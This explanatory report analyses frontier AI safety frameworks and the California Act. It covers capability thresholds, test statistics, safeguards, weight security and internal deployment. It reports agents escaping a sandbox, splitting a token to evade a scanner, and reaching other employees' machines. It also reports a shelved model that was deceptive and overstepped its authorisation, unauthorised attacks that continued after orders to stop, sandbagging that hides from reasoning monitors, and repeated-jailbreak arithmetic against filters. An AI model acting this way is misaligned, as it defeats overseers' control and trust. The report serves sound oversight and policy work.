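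The plan must also say when to test. Google DeepMind does a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. It reassesses a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. OpenAI has moved towards earlier testing since July 2026, when its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before external release.

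### Where three companies set their thresholds

The table below compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its document, so its column may soon be out of date.

| Route | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | High: automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates finding and exploiting useful flaws. Critical: exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or devises and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal | No threshold in this policy | Gives enough help with "high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
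| Chemical and biological weapons | High: gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. Critical: lets an expert develop a "highly dangerous novel threat vector", or completes the whole process without humans | Non-novel weapons: can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds. Novel weapons: can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise | Gives "low to medium resourced actors" help that adds expected harm at severe scale; a lower level covers "significant but not severe harm". Both include nuclear and radiological threats |
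| Automated AI research | High: equals a "mid-career research engineer assistant" for every OpenAI researcher. Critical: "fully automated AI R&D" | Can "fully substitute" for all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation | Lower: progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Higher: can "fully automate" any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
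| Loss of control | No threshold; four related abilities remain under research | Sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier is "plausible", given the system's access and abilities | The company "cannot rule out" that the model significantly undermines human control |

A drafter can't just copy a row, because the companies mostly wrote their thresholds for larger disasters than those the Act covers. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, far above the Act's 50 casualties. OpenAI's legal framework for California comes much closer to the Act, but it describes its second biological tier in much the same words as the High threshold in the older Preparedness Framework. Anthropic limits its threshold for novel weapons to events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. A developer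 working from the Act should start by checking whether its thresholds would cover a model that made possible an attack killing 60 people.

The policies also have gaps in coverage. Anthropic's has no cyber threshold, although the company's separate compliance framework covers cyber offence. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic sets a threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons in these documents, though the Act lists both kinds of weapon. OpenAI explains that a company can't fully study nuclear weapons on its own because much of the necessary information is classified.

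Automated AI research is not among the catastrophes that the Act lists. The companies track it because it could bring on the other dangers faster than anyone can prepare for them. It is also the hardest row to test. Anthropic illustrates its "doubling" with a year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, so that AI development advances by a factor of nine. Twice that rate of progress means fitting two such years into one:

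(3 × 3) × (3 × 3) = 81

Doubling every researcher's productivity would not necessarily meet the threshold, because twice the input may not produce twice the progress. In July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. It admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

A company can observe faster progress only after it has happened, which is part of the difficulty. One of the two parts of OpenAI's Critical definition is met when a new generation of models arrives in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running. OpenAI calls this a "lagging indicator." Google DeepMind's lower level also depends on a model that "has been used" to accelerate development. Thresholds like these can confirm a danger, but developers need another measure to warn them of it beforehand.

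### A simulated attack completed in 3 of 10 attempts

Suppose a framework sets its cyber threshold at finishing a simulated network attack in half of attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has built such a simulation, "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to the takeover of a corporate network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulation. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, which is below the threshold, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

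Three in ten is below half, so a developer might record that the model had not reached the threshold. Ten attempts can't support that. The exact 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true success rates that fit the result, runs from about 7% to 65%. A model that really succeeds half the time would finish three or fewer of ten attempts in about one series out of six:

(1 + 10 + 45 + 120) / 2^10 = 176 / 1,024 ≈ 17%

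The developer would need about 30 attempts, with the same observed rate, to rule out a true rate of 50%, since nine successes in 30 give an interval of about 15% to 49%.

AISI then received a later checkpoint, a version of the same model saved at another point in its development. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, this checkpoint finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The interval is now about 26% to 88%, so this result doesn't settle the matter either. It also doesn't establish that the later checkpoint is better, because if the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. Better evidence of improvement comes from a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which the earlier checkpoint never finished and the later one finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

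The phrase "in half of attempts" does not specify the rule for deciding whether the model has reached the threshold. If the observed rate must be at least 50%, the first checkpoint is below the threshold and the second has reached it. If the whole interval must lie above 50%, neither has reached it. A cautious developer could instead treat the threshold as reached unless the whole interval lies below 50%, in which case both have reached it. A developer that chooses the rule after seeing the scores can choose the result it prefers, so the framework should state the rule and the number of attempts in advance.

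A 50% success rate may also be the wrong threshold. An attacker who fails can try again, and if the attempts are independent, a 30% chance per attempt becomes a 97% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.7^10). A 7% chance per attempt becomes about 52%. On a real network, failed attempts might alert someone, but AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model also started with access to the network.

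For the same reasons, even ten successes out of ten on this simulation would not by themselves show that a model had reached OpenAI's High threshold, which refers to "reasonably hardened targets". The confidence interval reflects only chance variation on one undefended network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems, but said it could not be sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

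### A laboratory trial with novices

For biological weapons, testers also need to know whether a person can turn a model's advice into laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* what they describe as the largest public trial of this question. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI models. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

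The participants worked alone for eight weeks between June and August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Assessors judged the results without knowing who had used an AI model.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the chance of success by three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. So few people finished that the trial could hardly have detected a moderate benefit. Even if ten people in the model group had finished, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would have been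 well short of statistical significance.

Other results lean towards a small benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded against 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

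The transcripts suggest that the help was limited because models often produced wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, though they gave usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. It's unclear how much of this was the models' fault and how much was because the people using them had only four hours of training.

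A developer could cite the trial as evidence that models from mid-2025 probably did not multiply a novice's chance of success several times over in eight weeks, but not as evidence that those models gave no help. The trial is weak evidence of safety for a model released in late 2026, because the newer model may be able to supply correct DNA sequences. The developer would have to test for that before relying on the trial. The trial also counts against treating a high score on a written biology exam as proof that novices can do the work.

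None of the three companies states how large an increase counts as "meaningful" or "significant" help, so even if the result had been precise, two developers could accept the factor of 1.4 and still disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold. A drafter could set the minimum increase before the trial starts.

### How testers miss a dangerous ability

Testers can usually detect weak elicitation by giving the model a larger budget and seeing whether its score keeps rising. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt in its network simulations, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit. In a separate set of shorter tasks, AISI capped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time. Under that cap, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks every time. Without the cap, the model also solved the sixth every time.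 A developer should therefore report how the score changes with the budget, and what budget it thinks an attacker could afford.

Those six tasks also illustrate the opposite problem, a test that has become too easy. Mythos Preview solved all of them on every attempt, so they could no longer be used to measure the limit of its ability. This can happen quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models went from 27% to 76% on a hacking exercise between August and November 2025. An easy test is still useful because a model that fails it probably lacks the harder ability too. But once models pass it, the developer needs a harder one, and a framework that names a particular test should specify the score at which it will be replaced.

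A model may also recognise that it is being tested and act differently from how it would in real use. OpenAI calls it sandbagging when a model's test performance differs significantly from its performance under real conditions. The company plans to find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do.

A model's written reasoning sometimes shows that it has recognised a test, for instance by mentioning that a task looks artificial. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI suggested developers track how often models recognise tests and set "blocking thresholds" for it. But if the count falls, the model may have stopped recognising tests or merely stopped writing about them. A developer could also disguise the same task as ordinary work and compare the scores.

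When a model recognises that it is being tested, some results become less reliable than others. A model can hide an ability, but it can't easily fake a completed attack unless it cheats in the test environment. A high score is therefore still good evidence that a model has reached a threshold, while a low score is weak evidence that it hasn't if the model knew about the test. Tests of behaviour, such as whether a model would sabotage its developer's work, are less reliable still, because the reassuring result is the one a model could most easily fake. Anthropic cites this as a reason it can't guarantee that it will always be able to make a strong case that sabotage is unlikely.

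### Deciding when the evidence is unclear

Someone still has to turn these results into a classification. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis", and the same is true of OpenAI's holistic judgement. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomed the new lower thresholds but criticised the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability. Some judgement is unavoidable, but an outsider can detect its misuse more easily if the developer has written down which results would have led to a different classification.

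Developers often compare a new model with an earlier one as a shortcut. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on the finding that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. This comparison saves a great deal of testing, but a model that is weaker overall can still be stronger at the one skill that matters for a weapon, so the developer should compare that skill directly.

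According to gentic.news, Anthropic concluded in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had reached CB-1, its threshold for non-novel chemical and biological weapons, but not CB-2, its threshold for novel ones, and applied protections for both. In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic also wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model can do this without reaching CB-2, which requires it to replace a kind of expert of whom there may be only hundreds in the world.

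Anthropic had adopted that wording only two weeks before. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the earlier version concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and that Anthropic called the change a clarification. The new text is more specific, and Anthropic may be right that it describes the danger better, but it also looks harder to meet. When a developer redefines a threshold shortly before it classifies a model, it should publish the result under both definitions so that readers can see whether the change affected the outcome.

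gentic.news argues that high thresholds of this kind lean towards "not crossed". The reasoning is plausible for CB-2, because no responsible company will have a team build a novel weapon to see whether the model can guide it, and so the most direct proof will never exist. The site recommends intermediate warning levels, which a developer can test more easily. Google DeepMind's lower level for weapons that would cause "significant but not severe harm" works in roughly this way.

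A developer can also use precautionary classification, treating a model as having reached a threshold unless the developer can show otherwise. Anthropic adopted a form of this in October 2024, when it began to require an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. OpenAI announced in December 2025 that it would plan and evaluate "as though each new model could reach" the High level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) stated that early results for its unreleased model Astra were strong enough that the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named Astra the company's first model at the Critical level.

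Astra shows the main advantage of this approach, which is that the developer can act before the tests are complete. In the network example, this approach treats 3 successes in 10 as reaching the threshold because the interval extends past 50%. It will cause some false alarms, but these may be acceptable when missing a model that has reached the threshold could lead to deaths.

Developers can also use precaution as an excuse not to measure capabilities. If a developer applies the High label to every new model and stops testing for it, nobody learns how far past the threshold the models are or how close they are to the next one. The framework should require testing to continue after a precautionary classification. It should also state whether "cannot rule out" triggers the same safeguards as "reached", and what evidence would allow the developer to withdraw the classification.

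## Applying safeguards, securing model weights and deciding on release

Once a model reaches a capability threshold, the developer has to decide which safeguards to apply and whether they are good enough for release. A framework can settle much of this in advance by listing the safeguards each threshold requires before internal use and before release.

OpenAI made such a distinction among the models it released in September 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, while OpenAI treated two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, as High. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on tests and protections published with the release, Sol and Luna kept the GPT-5.6 series safeguards and Astra got additional ones.

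Safeguards also have to fit how harm could happen. OpenAI identified two possibilities for Astra. A malicious user could direct the model to attack a well-protected system, or the model could break into a system without being asked. Filtering users' requests does little to prevent the second, because there may be no forbidden request to block.

| Safeguard | How it works | OpenAI's version for Astra | Known limit |
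|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Training teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | Extra training against attempts to get round refusals; a stricter setting for accounts that look risky | Astra refused 91.5% of a set of adversarial cyber prompts, so 8.5% got past this layer |
| Classifiers | Separate programs scan conversations and block dangerous answers | A fast topic filter passes suspicious text to a slower model, which decides whether to block it | They can block legitimate work as well as miss dangerous requests |
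| Account checks and staged access | Riskier abilities go only to people the developer has vetted | A small group of testers first, then vetted defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue | Someone may steal or misuse a vetted account |
| Monitoring of the model's actions | Software looks for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions | It checks reasoning and actions, and can pause or end a task | It runs alongside the work, so harm can occur before it intervenes |
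| Weight security | Technical and staff controls keep people from copying the model | Encryption, access controls and limits on outbound network traffic | OpenAI names no security level |

Account checks matter most where the developer deliberately loosens the other safeguards. Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that required a working demonstration of a software flaw when it was used with standard access, and 92% with Daybreak Blue. Such demonstrations help defenders judge whether a flaw is serious. The safety of releasing the model to Daybreak Blue users depends heavily on who they are and whether they keep their accounts secure.

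A framework could link a capability threshold to safeguards like this: "If a model reaches our highest cyber threshold, we will block general users from developing exploits with it and allow this only for organisations we have verified. We will suspend those organisations' access within 24 hours if we find a bypass that works across many requests." An outsider could check each commitment against a record.

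### Repeated attempts at a filter

Suppose a filter stops 99% of forbidden requests and a user tries 500 times. If every attempt has the same 1% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 99.3%

Even a filter that stops 99.9% would let at least one request through about 39% of the time.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can overestimate or underestimate a user's chance of success. If a user repeats the same request, the same safeguard may block it all 500 times. A user who learns from each refusal will have a better chance than the formula predicts, and may find a universal jailbreak, a method that works on many different forbidden requests.

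The danger also depends on how much help the user needs. If an attack requires ten answers, and each has to get past the filter by luck, the chance of ten or more successes in 500 attempts is only about 3%. With a universal jailbreak, the user can get the other nine answers once the first gets through. Similarly, for biological weapons, OpenAI worries less about a single answer slipping past one layer, because an attacker would probably need repeated, tailored help. It also accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and tries to make them slow and expensive to find.

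Account bans reduce the number of attempts. If the developer bans an account after 20 attempts, the chance of at least one success per account falls to about 18% (1 − 0.99^20). However, someone with 25 accounts still gets 500 attempts, which brings the chance back to 99.3%. Bans therefore work only if new accounts are hard to get or the developer can tell when several accounts belong to the same person.

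Monitoring is meant to catch requests that get past the filter. If reviewers catch nine in ten before anyone can use the answer, the rate of undetected success falls to 0.1% per attempt, or about 2% over 20 attempts (1 − 0.999^20). This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated to the filter's, but a well-disguised request might fool both. OpenAI says it trained Astra's refusals of biological requests separately from its classifiers to make shared mistakes less likely.

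Developers should therefore report how well safeguards hold up as the number of attempts grows. OpenAI does so in one test, which Astra passes only if it withstands every attempt by an attacker that adapts to its answers. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, measured whether instructions hidden in external content could redirect the model. It estimated that an attack would succeed within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, compared with 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 91.5% refusal rate in the table is less informative because it doesn't show what happens when an attacker keeps trying. It also excludes the classifiers, which should make the full system harder to defeat.

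### Protecting the weights

Most of these safeguards work only while the developer is running the model. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without classifiers, account checks or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing. A framework should therefore base the level of weight security on what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

A developer can keep outsiders away from the weights by isolating its machines, encrypting stored copies and limiting how much data leaves its network. The last measure helps because a frontier model's weights are very large files. An employee with legitimate access gets past many of these controls, so the developer should also restrict who can copy the weights, require a second person's approval and log every access. OpenAI mentions an insider-risk programme for this purpose.

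The model may also attack the systems that contain it. OpenAI gave Astra 22 software targets modelled on components of its internal systems. Astra broke into 10 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke into one. OpenAI says its security doesn't depend on these components alone, because it adds further layers around them, such as hardened virtual machines.

Security levels rank protection by the strongest attacker it should stop. The research organisation RAND published a widely used scale in 2024. It runs from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. SL3 should stop criminal groups and insiders, and SL4 should stop the standard operations of leading state agencies.

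Anthropic claims to meet its own ASL-3 security level. That level doesn't cover sophisticated insiders or targeted state attacks, so it is below SL4 and arguably below SL3. OpenAI's system card has two paragraphs on security controls and names no level. States would have an interest in stealing a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems, and a reader can't tell whether OpenAI claims to be able to stop them.

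### Making the case that safeguards are adequate

The developer needs to show that its safeguards are enough, as well as list them. It needs to state what it claims they achieve, give evidence, estimate the remaining risk and name the person or body that accepted that risk.

A safety case brings these elements together. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context", and traces the practice to safety-critical industries. Because a safety case applies only to the context it describes, arguing that a model is safe behind classifiers and account checks would not justify publishing its weights.

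For a model like Astra, the main claim might be that general release will not materially raise the chance of a successful attack on a well-protected critical system. This depends on at least four narrower claims:

- ordinary users can't get the model to develop such attacks;
- vetted users are who they claim to be, and use the model for defence;
- the model doesn't carry out attacks on its own initiative;
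- nobody steals the weights.

Setting out the argument this way lets a critic find the weakest claim and ask what happens if it fails. The argument may still be dishonest, since a company that has already decided to release a model can write a persuasive safety case for it. One remedy is to have people outside the release team try to refute the argument and to keep a record of their objections.

Remaining risk is usually the hardest part to estimate, because nobody knows how many people will try to misuse a model or how skilled they will be. A developer could still estimate how many hours an expert would need to find a universal jailbreak and how quickly the developer could fix it. Those figures would be uncertain, but outside testers could challenge them, which they can't do if the developer says only that its safeguards are "sufficient".

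### How OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published its warning about Astra on 7 August 2026, within a day of reaching that conclusion. It also paused some internal work and introduced monitoring wherever Astra acted as an agent, including in training and evaluation. The monitoring included alerts that could lead staff to interrupt risky activity.

OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company held back some larger training runs for future Astra versions longer than that, and restarted one large run on 28 August after meeting new safety and security requirements.

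When OpenAI confirmed the Critical classification on 1 September, it said Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released the model two days later, but general users did not get its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access for advanced security work, and planned to extend that access to vetted defenders through Daybreak Blue.

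The new monitoring added a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). But the company took only 27 days to go from the first warning to release, including the time it needed to strengthen its safeguards, test them and judge the results.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and "OpenAI leadership" determined that the safeguards were sufficient. The system card's chapter on safeguards does not name the individuals responsible or mention any disagreement or the Safety and Security Committee. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says this committee "supposedly" has an effective right to halt a release. If a framework gives a committee that power, the published record should state whether the committee used it or considered using it.

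### What a transparency report must contain

Under the California Act, a developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Every frontier developer must include:

- its website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages and types of output that the model supports;
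- its intended uses, and any general restrictions or conditions on use.

A large frontier developer must also summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk under its framework, and their results;
- the extent to which outside evaluators took part;
- other steps it took to follow its framework for that model.

A system card that contains this information counts as a transparency report. The Act does not require the report to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable.

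Astra's system card is very long but unevenly detailed. OpenAI reports dozens of capability and behaviour tests but covers weight security in only two paragraphs. It describes the safeguards chapter as a public summary of an internal Safeguards Report, which contains details that could help attackers. The danger of helping attackers is a good reason to withhold how a filter works, but a weaker reason to leave out any overall estimate of remaining risk, since that would be of little use to them.

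In the chapter on severe risks, OpenAI measures Astra against its voluntary Preparedness Framework, not the Frontier Governance Framework that binds it in California, so readers checking legal compliance have to work out how the two correspond. The chapter also refers only to the "current" Preparedness Framework without identifying the version, though OpenAI was rewriting it in August. A drafter can avoid both problems by giving the legal framework's title and date and listing each commitment beside the evidence that the company met it.

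### What a reader could verify about Astra

The dates of the warning, the classification and the release are public, as is the system card's change log. On 9 September OpenAI expanded its explanation of the limits of its behaviour tests and removed a comparison chart to reduce confusion. On 22 September it corrected some of Astra's health scores. Readers can see from the log that the evidence changed after release, but they can't easily compare the two versions unless they kept the first.

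Outside testers support OpenAI's claim that Astra was much better at hacking than its predecessor. Irregular, a security company, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets, but OpenAI reported some in its own laboratory, including an attack on a browser that took Astra 41 hours in total. Different targets and conditions may explain the discrepancy, but outsiders can't repeat OpenAI's tests because it withheld the products' names while their makers fixed the flaws. The disagreement matters less because OpenAI chose the more cautious classification.

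It is harder to judge how well the filters work. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested a version of Astra with safeguards and found that it refused 82.9% of the requests SecureBio thought it should refuse. In OpenAI's test of severe biological requests, the model's safety score was 0.998 out of 1. The tests used different requests, and SecureBio has noted that the answers a model gives when it fails to refuse vary in how dangerous they are. Both results may therefore be accurate, but the gap shows how much a safety score depends on who chooses the requests.

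OpenAI also reports that four private organisations found no jailbreak that met its criteria for severity. It does not name them in that passage or state how many hours they spent. OpenAI itself found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop exploits. It added protections against these, but an outsider can't tell how well the protections work.

The evidence conflicts most on whether Astra would carry out an attack on its own initiative. OpenAI gave models extremely difficult hacking tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding test system. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on those targets in 55.4% of runs, while Astra never did. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AISI got the opposite ranking in a different simulation. Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims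 through software they rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some tests it kept attacking after AISI told it the targets were off limits.

AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently if it recognised the simulation, so the results don't show how often the released product would attack anyone. But they support OpenAI's warning that finding no attacks in one test doesn't mean Astra will respect limits elsewhere, and they make the monitoring more important.

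Some of that monitoring relies on the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling what this reasoning reveals. OpenAI instructed both models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. In another test, monitors that could also see actions caught every attack on the planted targets. But OpenAI concedes that it probably could not reliably detect covert underperformance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the decline in how well the company can monitor the model among the seven most important facts about the launch. This candid disclosure gives readers good reason to doubt a safety case that depends mainly on reading the model's reasoning.

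### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done.

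Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a trade-off behind this result. The new model was less likely to give up when a task became difficult. This persistence makes an agent more useful, but it may also make the agent more likely to ignore a limit that blocks its progress.

The decision is better evidence that OpenAI's review can stop a release than any promise in a framework, because the company gave up a planned product. But the press accounts give no score or test for "the bar", so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6 Astra had passed the same standard four weeks earlier or whether OpenAI had since raised it.

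Under the Act, a developer that decides not to release a model does not have to publish a transparency report or test results for it, even if its own staff continue to use the model.

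## Assessing risk from internal use and reporting it to the state

For a model used only inside the company that built it, the California Act relies on the developer's framework and a confidential summary that the developer sends to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

### Why a model can be dangerous before release

Developers use their newest models internally before customers get them. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners. It did not plan a general release, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

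A model used inside the company often has far more access than it would have as a product. A chatbot gives a customer code as text, while an engineer's agent may run the code with the engineer's credentials on the machines that train the next model. The agent may also help write safety tests or security controls. Some staff use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the safety filters in the product.

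Delaney and colleagues distinguish harm that a model causes on its own initiative from harm that an employee or contractor causes by misusing it. Either could lead to stolen weights, a weapon, a large cyberattack, or sabotage of the company's own research. For example, a model could corrupt the training data it helps produce for its successor, and the fault might pass into later models before anyone noticed.

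In future, developers may also use models internally for longer before releasing them. Once a model substantially speeds up AI research, its developer has a reason to keep it from competitors. So far, periods of internal use seem to have become shorter. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before releasing it, and Delaney and colleagues think that companies have released recent models sooner, though they often don't disclose how long they waited.

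### The internal deployment that OpenAI paused

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes in unusual detail how internal use of a model went wrong. OpenAI's agents also attacked Hugging Face that month. The post concerns a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods, which had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave staff limited, monitored access to the model.

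In one internal evaluation, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a task taken from a public contest. OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but the model followed the contest's instructions for submitting work on the public site GitHub. It spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and then uploaded its method. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it to set new records. This leak did little damage, but OpenAI could not have taken back a more dangerous one either.

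In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. It told the user that it was getting round the scanner. A monitor that judged each action separately could have approved every step.

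OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks and gave users a better view of the model's actions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task and can pause it. The user may then let the task continue. This is reasonable after a false alarm, but it leaves the decision with the person who wants the work finished.

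The evidence that the changes worked is encouraging but limited. OpenAI replayed a "small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of its unwanted actions, though the post gives no numbers. OpenAI had also designed the safeguards around failures of this kind, so the replay is weak evidence of how they would handle a new kind.

OpenAI rated every action that the safeguards missed as low severity. In one, the model tried to connect to other employees' machines without a good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on its machine, but the command timed out. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the "several weeks" since.

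### Three linked duties in the California Act

The Act deals with internal use in three provisions:

- Section 22757.12(a)(4) requires the framework to describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally".
- Section 22757.12(a)(10) requires the framework to describe how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.
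- Section 22757.12(d) requires the developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing.

The two framework provisions bind a developer only to the process it has described. The duty to send summaries under (d) is direct, but the framework largely determines whether there is an assessment to summarise, so a developer that promises little under (a)(10) will have little to report.

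An earlier version of the bill would have required developers to publicly disclose assessments of models they use internally. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in September 2025 that amendments had replaced this requirement with the confidential summaries.

### Gaps in the wording

The Act does not define "internal use". The ordinary meaning, a developer's own use of its model, fits better with the framework provisions, which mention extensive internal use alongside deployment and also mention models that circumvent oversight. Inside Global Tech (2025), a legal blog, suggested that the term may refer to updates or modifications to a model, but that is hard to reconcile with these provisions.

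Even the ordinary meaning of "internal use" may not cover testing, since a developer could argue that testing a model is not using it. Yet OpenAI's model escaped its sandbox during an evaluation, and Anthropic's models have also breached real systems during evaluations. A framework can rule out the developer's argument by counting as internal use every run in which a model could reach real systems, including training and evaluation runs.

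"Extensively" has no definition either. Suppose 2,000 employees use a model to summarise meetings, while six engineers let it change the code that trains its successor. Summarising meetings is the more extensive use by headcount, but the engineers' use is far more dangerous.

METR's example framework contains better triggers. Its hypothetical developer tests a model before giving new teams access to it, adding tools, or using it for significant internal operations. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines internal deployment by the model's tasks, such as AI research, producing training data and maintaining core infrastructure. A drafter could combine the two approaches: "Use is extensive once more than 100 employees have access, or once the model can change training, evaluation or security systems without a person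 approving each change." OpenAI described its paused deployment as "limited", so a test based only on headcount might not have required a review beforehand.

How much the phrase "any assessment" covers could depend on how many assessments the developer makes. A developer that commissions three must summarise all three, even if one is alarming. But if its framework provides for an internal-use assessment only when a model reaches the highest cyber threshold, a model just below that threshold could run the company's code all quarter without the developer having anything to summarise. The Act does not require the developer to tell the state that it made no assessment. OpenAI's framework covers internally deployed models only "in some cases", so what the state learns may depend on how OpenAI chooses those cases.

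The duty also applies only to frontier models, so a distilled model below the compute threshold could do much the same work inside the company without being covered.

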